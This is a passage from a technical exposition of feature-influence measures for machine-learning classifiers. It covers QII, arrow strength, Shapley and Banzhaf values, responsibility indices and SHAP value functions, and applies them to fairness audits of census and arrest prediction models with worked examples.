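Janzing and colleagues also show why measures of association cannot measure causal influence. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, can be positive when X has no effect on Y, because a common cause links them. Conditioning on that common cause, Z, can miss a real effect. If X is a copy of Z, it adds no information once Z is known, so the conditional mutual information is zero however strongly X affects Y. In model A, for example, the first coin's conditional mutual information with the output, given the second coin, is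 0, but the strength of its arrow is 1 bit. Comparing averages can also miss an effect. If an output is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, it depends on both coins, yet setting either one leaves the output's average at 1/2.

Arrow strength and QII are closely related when a model always gives the same output for the same input. Let p be the chance that redrawing a feature changes a particular person's classification. Average QII is the average of p, and the formula for arrow strength, C, reduces to the average of −log₂(1 − p), in bits. The logarithm gives more weight to people with unusual values. Suppose one applicant in a thousand carries a fraud flag and the model refuses exactly those applicants. Flagged applicants are rare but their p is close to 1, so they contribute half of the flag's average QII, compared with about 87% of its arrow strength.

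A number in bits is harder to explain to a rejected applicant than a probability, and it has no sign, so it can't show whether a feature helped her. It also measures something somewhat different from how much each cause contributes to an outcome. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that Janzing and colleagues did not intend arrow strength to measure such contributions.

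### Gender supplied and gender withheld

Datta and colleagues compared models with and without gender on two datasets. One comes from the US census, and the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other follows young Americans born between 1980 and 1984, and the models use age, gender, race, region, smoking and drug use to predict whether a person has been arrested. The results for income follow.

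| Model | Correlation of gender with output, supplied | Correlation, withheld | Average QII of gender, supplied | Average QII, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition, so they don't confirm that the other QII values are accurate. The experiment does show how little correlation reveals about a model's use of an input. Leaving gender out of the inputs changes the correlation by no more than 0.003 in any of the four models. The correlation also hardly varies among the four models that receive gender, although the support vector machine's decisions respond to gender almost four times as often as the forest's.

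The value of 0.036 is small partly because a random donor often has the same gender as the person. The census data contain 21,790 men and 10,771 women, so a redraw changes the gender field only about 44% of the time, and a model that used only gender would score about 0.44. When the redraw does change the field, the logistic regression changes its answer in roughly 8% of cases. Features with different numbers of values therefore have different maximum scores, which matters when ranking them.

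In another test, Datta and colleagues gave everyone in the census data a random ZIP code and made a fraction f of the codes discriminatory. In those areas, every member of the protected group received a negative result. The influence of gender rose almost linearly with f. Marital status, which had been the most influential feature, lost influence because it was pivotal for fewer people.

We would expect a straight line because the ZIP codes are random, so the influence of gender is an average of its influence in ordinary and discriminatory areas, weighted by f. The test confirms that QII detects a rule that uses the gender field. But because random ZIP codes carry no information about gender, the test doesn't cover the case that worries regulators, in which a lender never sees race and uses the neighbourhood in its place. In that case, the influence of race would be zero.

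### How many runs a score needs, and what it may reveal

An exact calculation pairs every person with every possible donor. For the 32,561 people in the census data, this means more than a billion altered inputs for each feature. The analyst can instead draw pairs at random and count how often the classification changes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the true value. For n pairs and results between 0 and 1,

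P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To keep the right-hand side below δ, we need n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 pairs. This number does not depend on the size of the dataset. Datta and colleagues used 37,000 pairs because they left out the factor of 2 in the exponent. Computing average QII took about a second for three of their models and more than five minutes for the support vector machine, which is slow to evaluate.

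The bound covers one score. To be 95% confident about all 13 features in the census data at once, the analyst needs about 31,270 pairs for each feature. An error of 0.01 is almost as large as the random forest's score for gender, which was 0.012. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many pairs. A gap between groups is harder to estimate because each group's approval rate has its own error and a small group has few people to sample.

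Published scores might also reveal information about people in the dataset. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, so that changing one person's record hardly affects the probability of any published result. Changing one record out of n moves most QII scores by no more than 2/n, so very little noise is enough. For influence on a gap between groups, the bound uses the size of the smaller group instead of n. Datta and colleagues report that for a racial group with 311 members, the noise exceeded 0.005, their limit for a useful score, 8% of the time. Their bound implies about 46% at the same privacy setting, so scores for small groups may be too noisy more often than they report.

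### Finding the inputs behind a gap

Even if gender has zero measured influence, a model may still discriminate through proxies such as marital status or occupation. Datta and colleagues accept this objection and recommend using the gap between the groups as the quantity of interest, then measuring every input's influence on it. A proxy that the model uses should then show a large influence, as lifting ability did in the moving company example, even if the model never receives the protected attribute.

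By the definition, influence on the gap is positive when redrawing a feature makes the gap smaller, but Datta and colleagues call such an influence negative in their discussion and figure. The numbers here follow the definition, so they have the opposite sign from the figure.

Marital status scored +0.09 for its influence on the gap between the sexes in predicted income, and sex itself scored +0.07. Five other features, including occupation and age, scored +0.02 each. Datta and colleagues emphasize that marital status ranks above sex, but they don't discuss the relationship field, which scored −0.09. That field records such things as whether someone is a husband, and it overlaps heavily with marital status. Yet redrawing it would widen the gap by as much as redrawing marital status would narrow it.

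Drug history scored −0.08 for its influence on the racial gap in predicted arrests, smoking −0.05 and race only +0.01. Drug history also had the most influence on outcomes overall. It is correlated with race, but the model's use of it made the gap smaller. A list of features correlated with race would have flagged drug history as a possible cause of the gap without showing this effect.

Datta and colleagues infer from the income results that a classifier would be fairer if it did not use the inputs that widen the gap. This is true if the same model is given random values for those inputs, but it may not be if developers remove the inputs and retrain, because the new model can rely more on other proxies. When Datta and colleagues retrained their decision tree without gender, its gap on the income data grew.

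A feature can have a high influence on the gap without being a proxy, although they also call it straightforward that such features are proxies. The tax office in the earlier example flags returns with exactly one of two boxes ticked. Suppose half the men tick both boxes and half tick neither, while every woman ticks one, with half the women choosing each box. The office then flags all the women and none of the men. Redrawing either box gives everyone a 50% chance of a flag and closes the gap, so each box has an influence of 1. Yet each box, taken alone, is unrelated to sex, since half of the men and half of the women tick it.

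The measure can also miss proxies. If a model follows the majority of three fields that always match gender, the gap is 1, but redrawing any one field changes no decision because the other two still form a majority, so all three score zero. Redrawing several inputs at once would reveal them.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy use in terms of a program's intermediate results instead of its inputs. An intermediate result counts as a proxy if it is strongly associated with the protected information and has a causal influence on the output. In the tax office, "exactly one box ticked" meets both conditions. Finding such proxies requires access to the program's internals, so black-box access is not enough. The companion paper, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the definition to discrimination and gives a procedure for removing proxy uses that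 a human judge finds unacceptable.

Datta and colleagues give the example of SAT scores, which may be a proxy for several protected attributes but which most people accept in university admissions. QII can measure how much the scores affect a gap, but people must still judge whether that is discrimination. Datta and colleagues also treat it as a policy question whether to condemn a model that receives gender but doesn't use it, since supplying the field may suggest an intent to discriminate.

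### Training a model to limit the influence

Developers can use the same random draw to change a model. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, start from loan officers who charge white applicants less interest:

y = β₀ − x₁ − z

Here β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's salary, and z encodes race, with higher values for white applicants. The wealth of the neighbourhood, x₂, plays no part in the decisions but has a correlation r with race. If a bank trains a model on these decisions and leaves out race, the model learns

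ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

The neighbourhood now partly serves as a proxy for race. Removing the protected attribute has produced redlining, although nobody intended it and the officers ignored the neighbourhood.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose training the model with race included and removing its influence afterwards. For each applicant, the finished model averages its predictions over races drawn at random from the population:

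ŷ(x) = E[ŷ(x, Z′)]

where Z′ is the random draw. In the example, this replaces z with its average, and the neighbourhood never enters. The prediction no longer responds to the applicant's race, and the other features keep the influence they had in the full model.

The experiments used logistic regression. On artificial data, as the correlation between one feature and the protected attribute increased, the feature's influence grew in the model trained without the attribute and stayed level in the averaged model. The other experiments used three real datasets, on repeat offending, credit and income. Most of the competing fairness methods achieved smaller gaps between groups than the averaged model. However, those methods either responded to the protected attribute or changed the influence of a feature closely correlated with it, and their accuracy was significantly lower.

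The method stops a model from turning features into substitutes for race or gender during training, but it does not remove every gap. The moving company's strength-only model has no influence of gender to average away, so the method would leave it unchanged, with its gap of 0.40. Grabowicz and colleagues accept this because the law allows an employer to use a feature that serves a business necessity. They say the developer must first correct the feature if it is itself the product of discrimination, as a salary may be. They also warn that people can misuse any fairness objective to justify a system, and that earlier researchers have built models for which influence measures falsely show no effect of a protected attribute.

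### Similar tests in recent audits

Some audit methods from 2026 work much like the version of QII with a fixed reference person. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor scores every applicant twice, once as submitted and once with neutral values in the fields she has listed as proxies. If the outcome changes, she flags the decision. The test takes only two queries per applicant, and each flag gives her a concrete example of the change, but the test misses any proxy she has not listed. Measuring the influence of every input on the gap requires no list but takes many more queries.

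*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, adds a control. The auditor replaces a disadvantaged group's proxy values with values from a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. Some change is legitimate, because a feature correlated with group membership may also affect the risk of disease. The auditor therefore subtracts the change found in a matched setting without any disparity. QII has no such baseline, so a high score alone doesn't show whether a model's use of a feature is medically sound or unfair.

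Other methods examine only part of what QII combines. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) maps how the difference between groups varies with a feature such as age or monthly income. This can show that a gap is concentrated at certain incomes, but the income field may not be causing it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) measures how well a feature could act as a proxy, based on its relationship to group membership and independent of any prediction task. It also offers a way to reduce that capacity without deleting the feature. A feature with a high capacity may still have no effect on a given model, and the auditor can check this by replacing its values with random ones.

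All measures of influence on a gap depend on access that outside auditors often lack. *Access Denied* (2025) argues that this lack of access is why so many audit methods are designed for people who cannot query the model or have no labelled data. Auditors may also not know which group each person belongs to, and may guess race from other information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that such guesses systematically shrink the disparities estimated by regression, even when most guesses are right, and can also create false signs of unfairness.

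A similar error would affect QII. Suppose an auditor of the moving company has to guess each applicant's gender and misclassifies 10% of the men and 10% of the women, regardless of how strong they are. If there are equal numbers of men and women, she would find hiring rates of 56% and 24% instead of 60% and 20%. The influence of lifting ability on the gap would then appear to be 0.32, when it is really 0.40.

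## Replacing several inputs and dividing the effect among them

Redrawing one input at a time misses any influence that features have only in combination. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that approves only people who are old and have a high income. If we redraw either the age or the income of a young applicant with a low income, the classifier still refuses her because of the other feature. Each feature therefore has zero measured influence on her decision, even though the classifier uses only these two features and would approve her if both changed.

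When Datta and colleagues calculated how much each feature influenced the classification of each of 19,537 people in the census data, more than half of the people had a score of zero for every feature. Those people could learn from their scores only that no single feature had influenced their classification.

The natural remedy is to redraw several features together. For a set S of features, the set influence is

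ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

where X₋ₛUₛ is the person with all the features in S replaced by those of one random donor. If S contains a single feature, this is the same measure as before.

Taking the values from the same donor affects the measured influence. In the earlier example, the model follows the majority of three fields that always match gender, and redrawing any one field changed nothing. If half the applicants are men and we copy two fields from one donor, the donor is of the other sex half the time, and the decision then flips. Men and women end up with the same approval rate, so the gap falls from 1 to 0 and the pair has an influence of 1. With a separate donor for each field, both fields would change only a quarter of the time, and the gap would fall only to 1/2.

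A set influence belongs to the whole set, but an applicant usually wants a number for each feature. The building block for this is the marginal contribution of feature i to a set S, which is the influence that i adds when we redraw it along with S:

mᵢ(S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S)

Suppose half of all people are old and half have a high income, independently of each other, and let ι(S) be the probability that redrawing S changes the young applicant's decision. Her age contributes nothing if we redraw it alone. If we have already redrawn her income, redrawing her age as well raises the probability from 0 to 1/4, so age contributes 1/4.

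### The average over all orders

To combine these contributions, Datta and colleagues chose the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the features entering a room one at a time in random order. Each newcomer receives its marginal contribution to the set already in the room, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ mᵢ(Pᵢ)

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over all n! orders, and Pᵢ is the set of features that enter before i. Many orders put the same set before i, so we can also sum over sets:

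φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · mᵢ(S)

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight in square brackets is the chance of getting S if we first pick a size from 0 to n − 1 at random and then pick a set of that size.

Two features can be redrawn in two orders. For the young applicant with a low income, age contributes 0 if it is redrawn first and 1/4 if it is redrawn second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/8. Income also gets 1/8. An old applicant with a high income is approved, and redrawing either feature alone reverses the decision with probability 1/2. Redrawing the other feature as well raises that probability to 3/4. Each feature therefore contributes 1/2 if it is redrawn first and 1/4 if it is redrawn second, which gives it a Shapley value of 3/8.

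A score can be negative, as in the case of an old applicant with a low income who is refused. Redrawing her income gets her approved half the time. Redrawing her age as well reduces this to a quarter, because she may lose the advantage of being old. Income scores 3/8, and age scores −1/8 because it worked against the refusal.

### Axioms for the Shapley value

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Under symmetry, two features that make the same contribution to every set get the same score. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never contributes anything scores zero. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to ι(N), the influence of all n features together. Additivity concerns games, which are functions that assign a value to every set. It requires a feature's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in each.

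In the 2015 paper, symmetry, additivity and the dummy axiom together forced every influence to be zero. They don't here, because this version of symmetry doesn't require influence to stay the same when a feature's values are renamed.

Datta and colleagues consider efficiency natural. When the quantity of interest is whether a person keeps her actual classification, the scores add up to the share of people who get a different one. If nearly everyone gets the same classification as she does, randomly changing her inputs can't matter much. But if a lender approves one person in a hundred, the scores add up to 0.99 for each approved applicant and only 0.01 for each refused applicant, who has the most reason to ask for an explanation.

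They do not find additivity natural, because it would imply that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies the influences too, which they consider hard to justify. They therefore rely on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young, which replaces additivity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity. Under monotonicity, if a feature contributes at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its score in the first game must be at least as high. For instance, if gender had a consistently larger effect on one loan application than on another, the report on the first should give gender a higher score.

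One proof of the theorem assumes a rule that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity, and splits a game into interactions. The interaction of a single feature is its own influence. The interaction of a pair is the pair's influence minus the sum of the two single influences. The interaction of a larger set is its influence minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets, so ι(S) is the sum of all interactions within S. A feature's marginal contributions depend only on the interactions that include it.

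1. If every interaction is zero, all features are interchangeable and the total is zero, so every score is zero.
2. Otherwise, take a feature i that is missing from at least one nonzero interaction, and delete all the interactions that lack it. Its marginal contributions stay the same, so by monotonicity its score does too. The new game has fewer interactions. If the rule's scores are already settled for such games, they settle i's score here.
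3. The remaining features belong to every nonzero interaction. They are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency fixes the sum.

Working up from games with no interactions, we can show that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms. But it is additive whichever axioms we derive it from, and efficiency alone makes the total double when the quantity of interest doubles. Young's theorem therefore gives Datta and colleagues a better argument for the formula, but it doesn't remove the behaviour they objected to. That behaviour seems harmless, since it is what happens when somebody reports probabilities as percentages.

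### Giving every set the same weight

The Banzhaf index, which counted swings in voting, extends to set influence if we give every set the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ mᵢ(S)

The measure equals the Shapley value with two features, but the two can differ with three. Suppose a model approves only people who meet three conditions, each of which half the population meets independently. For an applicant who meets all three, redrawing one, two or three features changes the decision with probability 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8, respectively.

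| Features already redrawn | Sets of this size | Marginal contribution | Shapley weight per set | Banzhaf weight per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Each of the three features has a Shapley value of 7/24, and these values sum to 7/8, the influence of all three together. Each feature has a Banzhaf index of 9/32, and these sum to 27/32, which is 1/32 less than their joint influence.

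In exchange, the Banzhaf index has a property that Datta and colleagues call 2-efficiency, which means that when we merge two features, the new feature's score is the sum of the two old scores. In the example, merging two conditions gives 9/16 under both formulas. The two Banzhaf scores of 9/32 also add up to 9/16, but the two Shapley values add up to 7/12, which is slightly more. This could matter for the census data, which record schooling twice, as a level and as a number. With the Shapley value, the total credit that schooling gets depends on whether an analyst enters one field or two, but with the Banzhaf index it doesn't.

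The two formulas also weight set sizes differently. With the 13 features of the census data, the effect of changing a feature alone gets 1/13 of the weight in its Shapley value but only 1/4,096 in its Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index mostly reflects the effect of changing the feature when around six others are changed too. Datta and colleagues prefer the Shapley value where even small sets may have large effects. They describe both measures as suited to an analyst who assumes nothing about which changes are possible or desirable, and suggest other weights where only a few inputs can change at once.

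### Causes that need other changes first

Philosophers have a similar problem with joint causes. Under the simplest test of causation, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, apply this test to an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. Changing any one vote would not have changed the result, so by this test none of his voters caused his victory.

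Chockler and Halpern build on an earlier, more permissive definition by Halpern and Pearl, which has three conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have happened. There must be some contingency, meaning a change to other variables, that by itself leaves the outcome in place but makes it depend on the cause. And the cause must contain nothing superfluous. If five of the other voters had chosen Mr G, the vote would have been 6 to 5 and any one of the six remaining supporters could have reversed it, so each of the eleven voters is a cause.

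The second condition needs an extra requirement when events lie between the cause and the outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. The same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause too, but the full definition excludes it by also requiring that the outcome still occur when intermediate events, such as his rock missing the bottle, keep their actual values. A classifier seen only through its inputs and outputs has no intermediate events, so feature i is a cause of the decision if we can change some other features without altering the decision, and then alter it by changing i as well. Datta and colleagues point out that this is the same comparison as in a marginal contribution.

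Chockler and Halpern use the definition to assign each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has responsibility 0. A voter in the 11–0 election has responsibility 1/6, and a voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has responsibility 1. They define blame as the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has blame 1/10.

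In their appendix, Datta and colleagues connect responsibility with the Deegan–Packel index of 1978. This index applies only to games in which every set either wins, with a value of 1, or loses, with a value of 0. For a classifier, we can say that a set wins if some change to its features would reverse the decision. A winning set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also wins. The index is

δᵢ = (1/|M|) Σ 1/|S|

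where M is the collection of minimal winning sets and the sum runs over those that contain i. Each minimal set is equally likely to form, and its members share the credit equally.

| Applicant | Decision | Shapley value (age, income) | Responsibility (age, income) | Deegan–Packel (age, income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | Refused | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Old, low income | Refused | −1/8, 3/8 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
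| Old, high income | Approved | 3/8, 3/8 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

### An error in the voting example

To show that the two ideas match, Datta and colleagues calculate the Deegan–Packel index for an election with n = 2k + 1 voters who all chose Mr B. A set of voters counts as winning if it could have changed the result, so the minimal winning sets are those with k + 1 members. They obtain an index of 1/(k + 1) for each voter, which equals the voter's degree of responsibility.

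The calculation contains a mistake. They count the minimal sets that include a given voter as C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k people from all n voters. The other k members must come from the remaining n − 1 voters, so the count should be C(n − 1, k). With eleven voters, their formula puts each voter in 462 of the 462 possible groups of six, which would mean that nobody is ever left out. The correct number is 252. The index is then

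δᵢ = C(n − 1, k) / C(n, k + 1) · 1/(k + 1) = (k + 1)/n · 1/(k + 1) = 1/n

or 1/11 instead of 1/6. This had to be so, because the index always adds up to 1 and the eleven voters are interchangeable.

The claimed match with responsibility therefore fails. Averaging 1/|S| over only the minimal sets that include the voter restores it in this example, giving 1/6, but the result is no longer the Deegan–Packel index. Datta and colleagues also state that the index equals a voter's blame if everyone is equally likely to prefer either candidate. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a vote for Mr B when the ten others toss fair coins has a blame of about 0.40, which matches neither number. None of this affects the experiments, which use the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index.

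Zick, one of the three creators of QII, later returned to the idea with Biradar and Viswanathan in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021). They argue that the Shapley value is not the best way to summarize causes, because it also counts sets that change more features than needed to reverse the prediction. They work with the minimal winning sets and give axioms that uniquely determine each of several indices. The central axiom for responsibility is that a feature never scores lower than one whose smallest minimal set is larger. For the Deegan–Packel index, the central axiom is that belonging to additional minimal sets never lowers a feature's score.

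These indices give a clearer answer to an applicant who wants to know what would have had to be different. The old applicant with a low income learns that income was the whole reason, without having to interpret a −1/8 for age. But a set wins if some change to its inputs would reverse the decision, however rare the required values. Suppose the lender adds a rule that approves anyone who earns over ten million a year. A change in income alone would now get the young applicant with a low income approved, so income becomes the only minimal set. The score for her age drops from 1/2 to 0 on both indices. The Shapley value would hardly move, since almost no donor earns that much.

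### Redrawing features or keeping them

Most other Shapley methods for explaining models, including the widely used SHAP, start from the opposite end. QII begins with the whole person and redraws features. The others begin with an unknown person and fill in known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function, which defines the prediction when only some features are known, often the most consequential choice in such methods. With the marginal value function, we fix the known features at the person's values and draw the rest from their joint distribution in the population, ignoring what we know:

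w(S) = E[f(xₛ, U_{N∖S})]

Here x is the person, U is a random donor, N is the set of all features, and N∖S contains those that are not in S. For a single person, the set influence in QII is

ι(S) = f(x) − E[f(x_{N∖S}, Uₛ)] = w(N) − w(N∖S)

because redrawing S amounts to knowing everything except S. Game theorists call two games related in this way duals of each other.

The Shapley values of the two games are the same. Take any order of the features, and let S be the features before i and T those after it. When i joins S in the QII game, its marginal contribution is

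ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S) = w(N∖S) − w(N∖(S ∪ {i})) = w(T ∪ {i}) − w(T)

The right-hand side is i's contribution in the other game when the features enter in reverse order. Every order has exactly one reverse, so i's average contribution over all orders is the same in both games.

We can check this for the young applicant with a low income, using the model's output as the quantity of interest so that scores count towards approval. If we know nothing about the applicant, her chance of approval is 1/4. Once we know that she is young, it is zero, and learning her income does not change it. Age therefore contributes −1/4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In QII, it contributes 0 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second. The average is −1/8 either way, which is negative because her age counts against approval.

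A personal QII report that uses the Shapley value is therefore the same as a Shapley attribution with the marginal value function, so any objection to one applies to the other. The Banzhaf indices are also equal, because S and T have the same weight.

Minimal sets do not have this symmetry. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) applies the same indices to features that are kept at their current values. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take. In the paper's example, a lender approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score over 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three such explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Responsibility is 1 each for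 credit score and bank balance, and 1/2 each for age and purpose.

Responsibility can instead be computed from the changes that would reverse the approval. The credit score and the balance must both fall, and either age or purpose must also change. Every minimal set of changes then has three members, and all four features have responsibility 1/3. The credit score therefore matters more than age as a sufficient reason for the decision, but the two matter equally as changes that would reverse it. Users of these indices have to state which of the two they are measuring. They also have to find the minimal sets, which is intractable for most common types of model and, for abductive explanations, relies on the model's internal structure.

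### An earlier method with the same formula

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the Shapley value to explain single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), six years before QII. Datta and colleagues do not cite them. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits the pair with introducing the idea, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, describes itself as an extension of their method.

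Earlier methods that ignored one feature at a time had the same weakness. The expression "1 OR 1" equals 1 because at least one part is 1. If the first part is hidden, the answer is still 1, so the first part seems irrelevant. By the same argument, so does the second. The refused applicant is in the same situation, because either of two features is enough to keep the decision the same.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution starts from known features. The chance that the result is 1 is 3/4 when neither part is known, and 1 when either or both are known. Knowing either part alone therefore adds 1/4, and knowing both also adds only 1/4. The interaction is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. They divide every interaction equally among the features involved, so each part gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. They prove that this division always gives the Shapley value.

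Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method differs from QII mainly in where the replacement values come from. It treats all combinations of feature values as equally likely, while QII draws values from the population. The lender in the earlier example requires a job and a clean record, and half of the applicants have both while half have neither. For an applicant with both, the uniform draw gives each feature 3/8, as in the age and income case. QII takes both values from the same donor, so redrawing both reverses the decision only half the time, and each feature gets 1/4. QII also covers groups and gaps between groups, which the earlier method did not.

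An exact calculation needs a value for every set of features, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the Shapley value by sampling:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random donor.
2. Give the donor the person's values for feature i and everything before it in the order, and run the model.
3. Restore the donor's own value of feature i and run the model again.
4. Record the difference, repeat, and take the average.

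In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many combinations of feature values there are, and real models usually need fewer. With eight types of classifier and 23 datasets, a laptop usually produced an explanation in under a minute. Two types of classifier that predict more slowly took longer on some datasets, and one took more than an hour on a heart dataset with 279 features. The researchers report that oncologists found such explanations of a breast cancer model very useful, but they give no details of how they established this.

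### Reports for three people

Datta and colleagues used the Shapley value to write reports for people with surprising classifications. One was for Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam who left school after the 11th grade, works in craft and repair, and has never married. The model, a decision forest, classified him as having a low income although he had capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 have a low income, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin had counted against him. According to his report, the largest influences towards the low-income classification were his marital status, his relationship field and his education.

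Mr Y, aged 27, had even higher gains, $41,310, and only a preschool education. His occupation in farming and fishing had the most influence on his low-income classification, and his schooling had surprisingly little. For Mr Z, from the arrests data, the model predicted an arrest although he had no history of drug use or smoking, the two features one would expect to lead to that prediction. His race, birth year and gender had the most influence. He is Black, and because the method changes the race field itself, the score shows that the model was using race and not only something correlated with it.

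Mr X's report shows that other features had more effect than race, not that race had no effect. It also doesn't show that he would have been classified as a high earner if he had been married. The young applicant with a low income has a nonzero score for her age, even though changing her age alone would not help her. The scores depend on how the data divide information about a person into fields. Marital status and relationship overlap, as do the two records of schooling, so the credit for one fact about Mr X may be split between two scores.

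Thirteen features form 8,192 sets and more than six billion orders, so these reports also rely on sampling. On an ordinary computer, a personal report using the Shapley value with 37,000 samples took 6.85 seconds for logistic regression, 7.78 for a decision tree and 9.30 for a decision forest. The kernel support vector machine took 2,522 seconds (42 minutes) because each prediction requires many distance calculations. The Banzhaf index took about as long in every case.

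Datta and colleagues aimed for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. A marginal contribution can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of a probability. If each sample is one such contribution, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most about 0.014 for 37,000 samples. That is precise enough to identify the largest influences on Mr X's classification, but may not be enough to rank features whose scores are close to zero.

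## Choosing values for the features that are left out

To calculate a Shapley value for an applicant's age, an analyst needs the model's prediction based on the applicant's age but not their income. Most models can't run with a blank field, so the analyst has to supply the missing values. The marginal value function takes them from a random person of any age, while the conditional value function takes them from people of the applicant's age. When features are correlated, the two can give very different scores, and researchers have argued over which to use since 2019.

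### SHAP's definition and its software

The argument began with SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, a method and software library from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods explain a prediction with the same kind of sum:

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ

Here S is the set of known features, φ₀ is the prediction when nothing is known, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and the sum runs over the features in S. Lundberg and Lee require efficiency (which they call local accuracy), monotonicity (which they call consistency), and a third property, that missing features add nothing. They claim that only the Shapley value has all three.

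Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give as a counterexample a rule that adds the features in a fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution. This rule also has the three properties, but it can differ greatly from the Shapley value. In one example, a model multiplies three features, each of which is usually 0 and rarely 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the rule gives nearly all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives each about a third. Lundberg and Lee had dropped the symmetry axiom from Young's theorem as redundant, and the counterexample shows that the axiom is necessary. Even with symmetry restored, the theorem doesn't determine the value function.

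Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional one. For a person x, the two value functions are

conditional: E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ] = Σ f(xₛ, u) · P(u | xₛ)
marginal: E[f(xₛ, U)] = Σ f(xₛ, u) · P(u)

where both sums run over all combinations u of values for the features outside S. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows the difference on a table of records. For the conditional version, we keep only the rows that match the person on the known features and average the model's outputs. For the marginal version, we keep every row, overwrite the known features with the person's values, run the model on the altered rows and average those outputs.

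The conditional value function is hard to compute, because each set of known features needs its own distribution and few rows match a person on several features at once. Lundberg and Lee therefore assumed that the features are independent, which makes P(u | xₛ) equal to P(u) and the two value functions equal. The theory of SHAP thus used the conditional value function, while the software computed the marginal one as an approximation.

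Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, finds the scores by regression. It chooses the φᵢ so that g(S) comes as close as possible to the value function across the sets, minimizing the squared differences with the weights

k(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With 13 features, a set of one feature has a weight of 1/13 and a set of six has a weight of about 1/6,000. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the sum to be exact for them. With these weights, the solution is the Shapley value of whatever value function the analyst puts in, so the regression works equally well with either.

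### Credit for a coin that the model ignores

Model A in the two-coin example outputs the value of the first coin and ignores the second. If both coins are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average output, so the scores must add up to 1/2.

With the conditional value function, learning either coin raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because the coins always agree. Learning the other coin then adds nothing, so each coin's Shapley value is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4. With the marginal value function, the first coin adds 1/2 and the second coin adds nothing in either order, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0.

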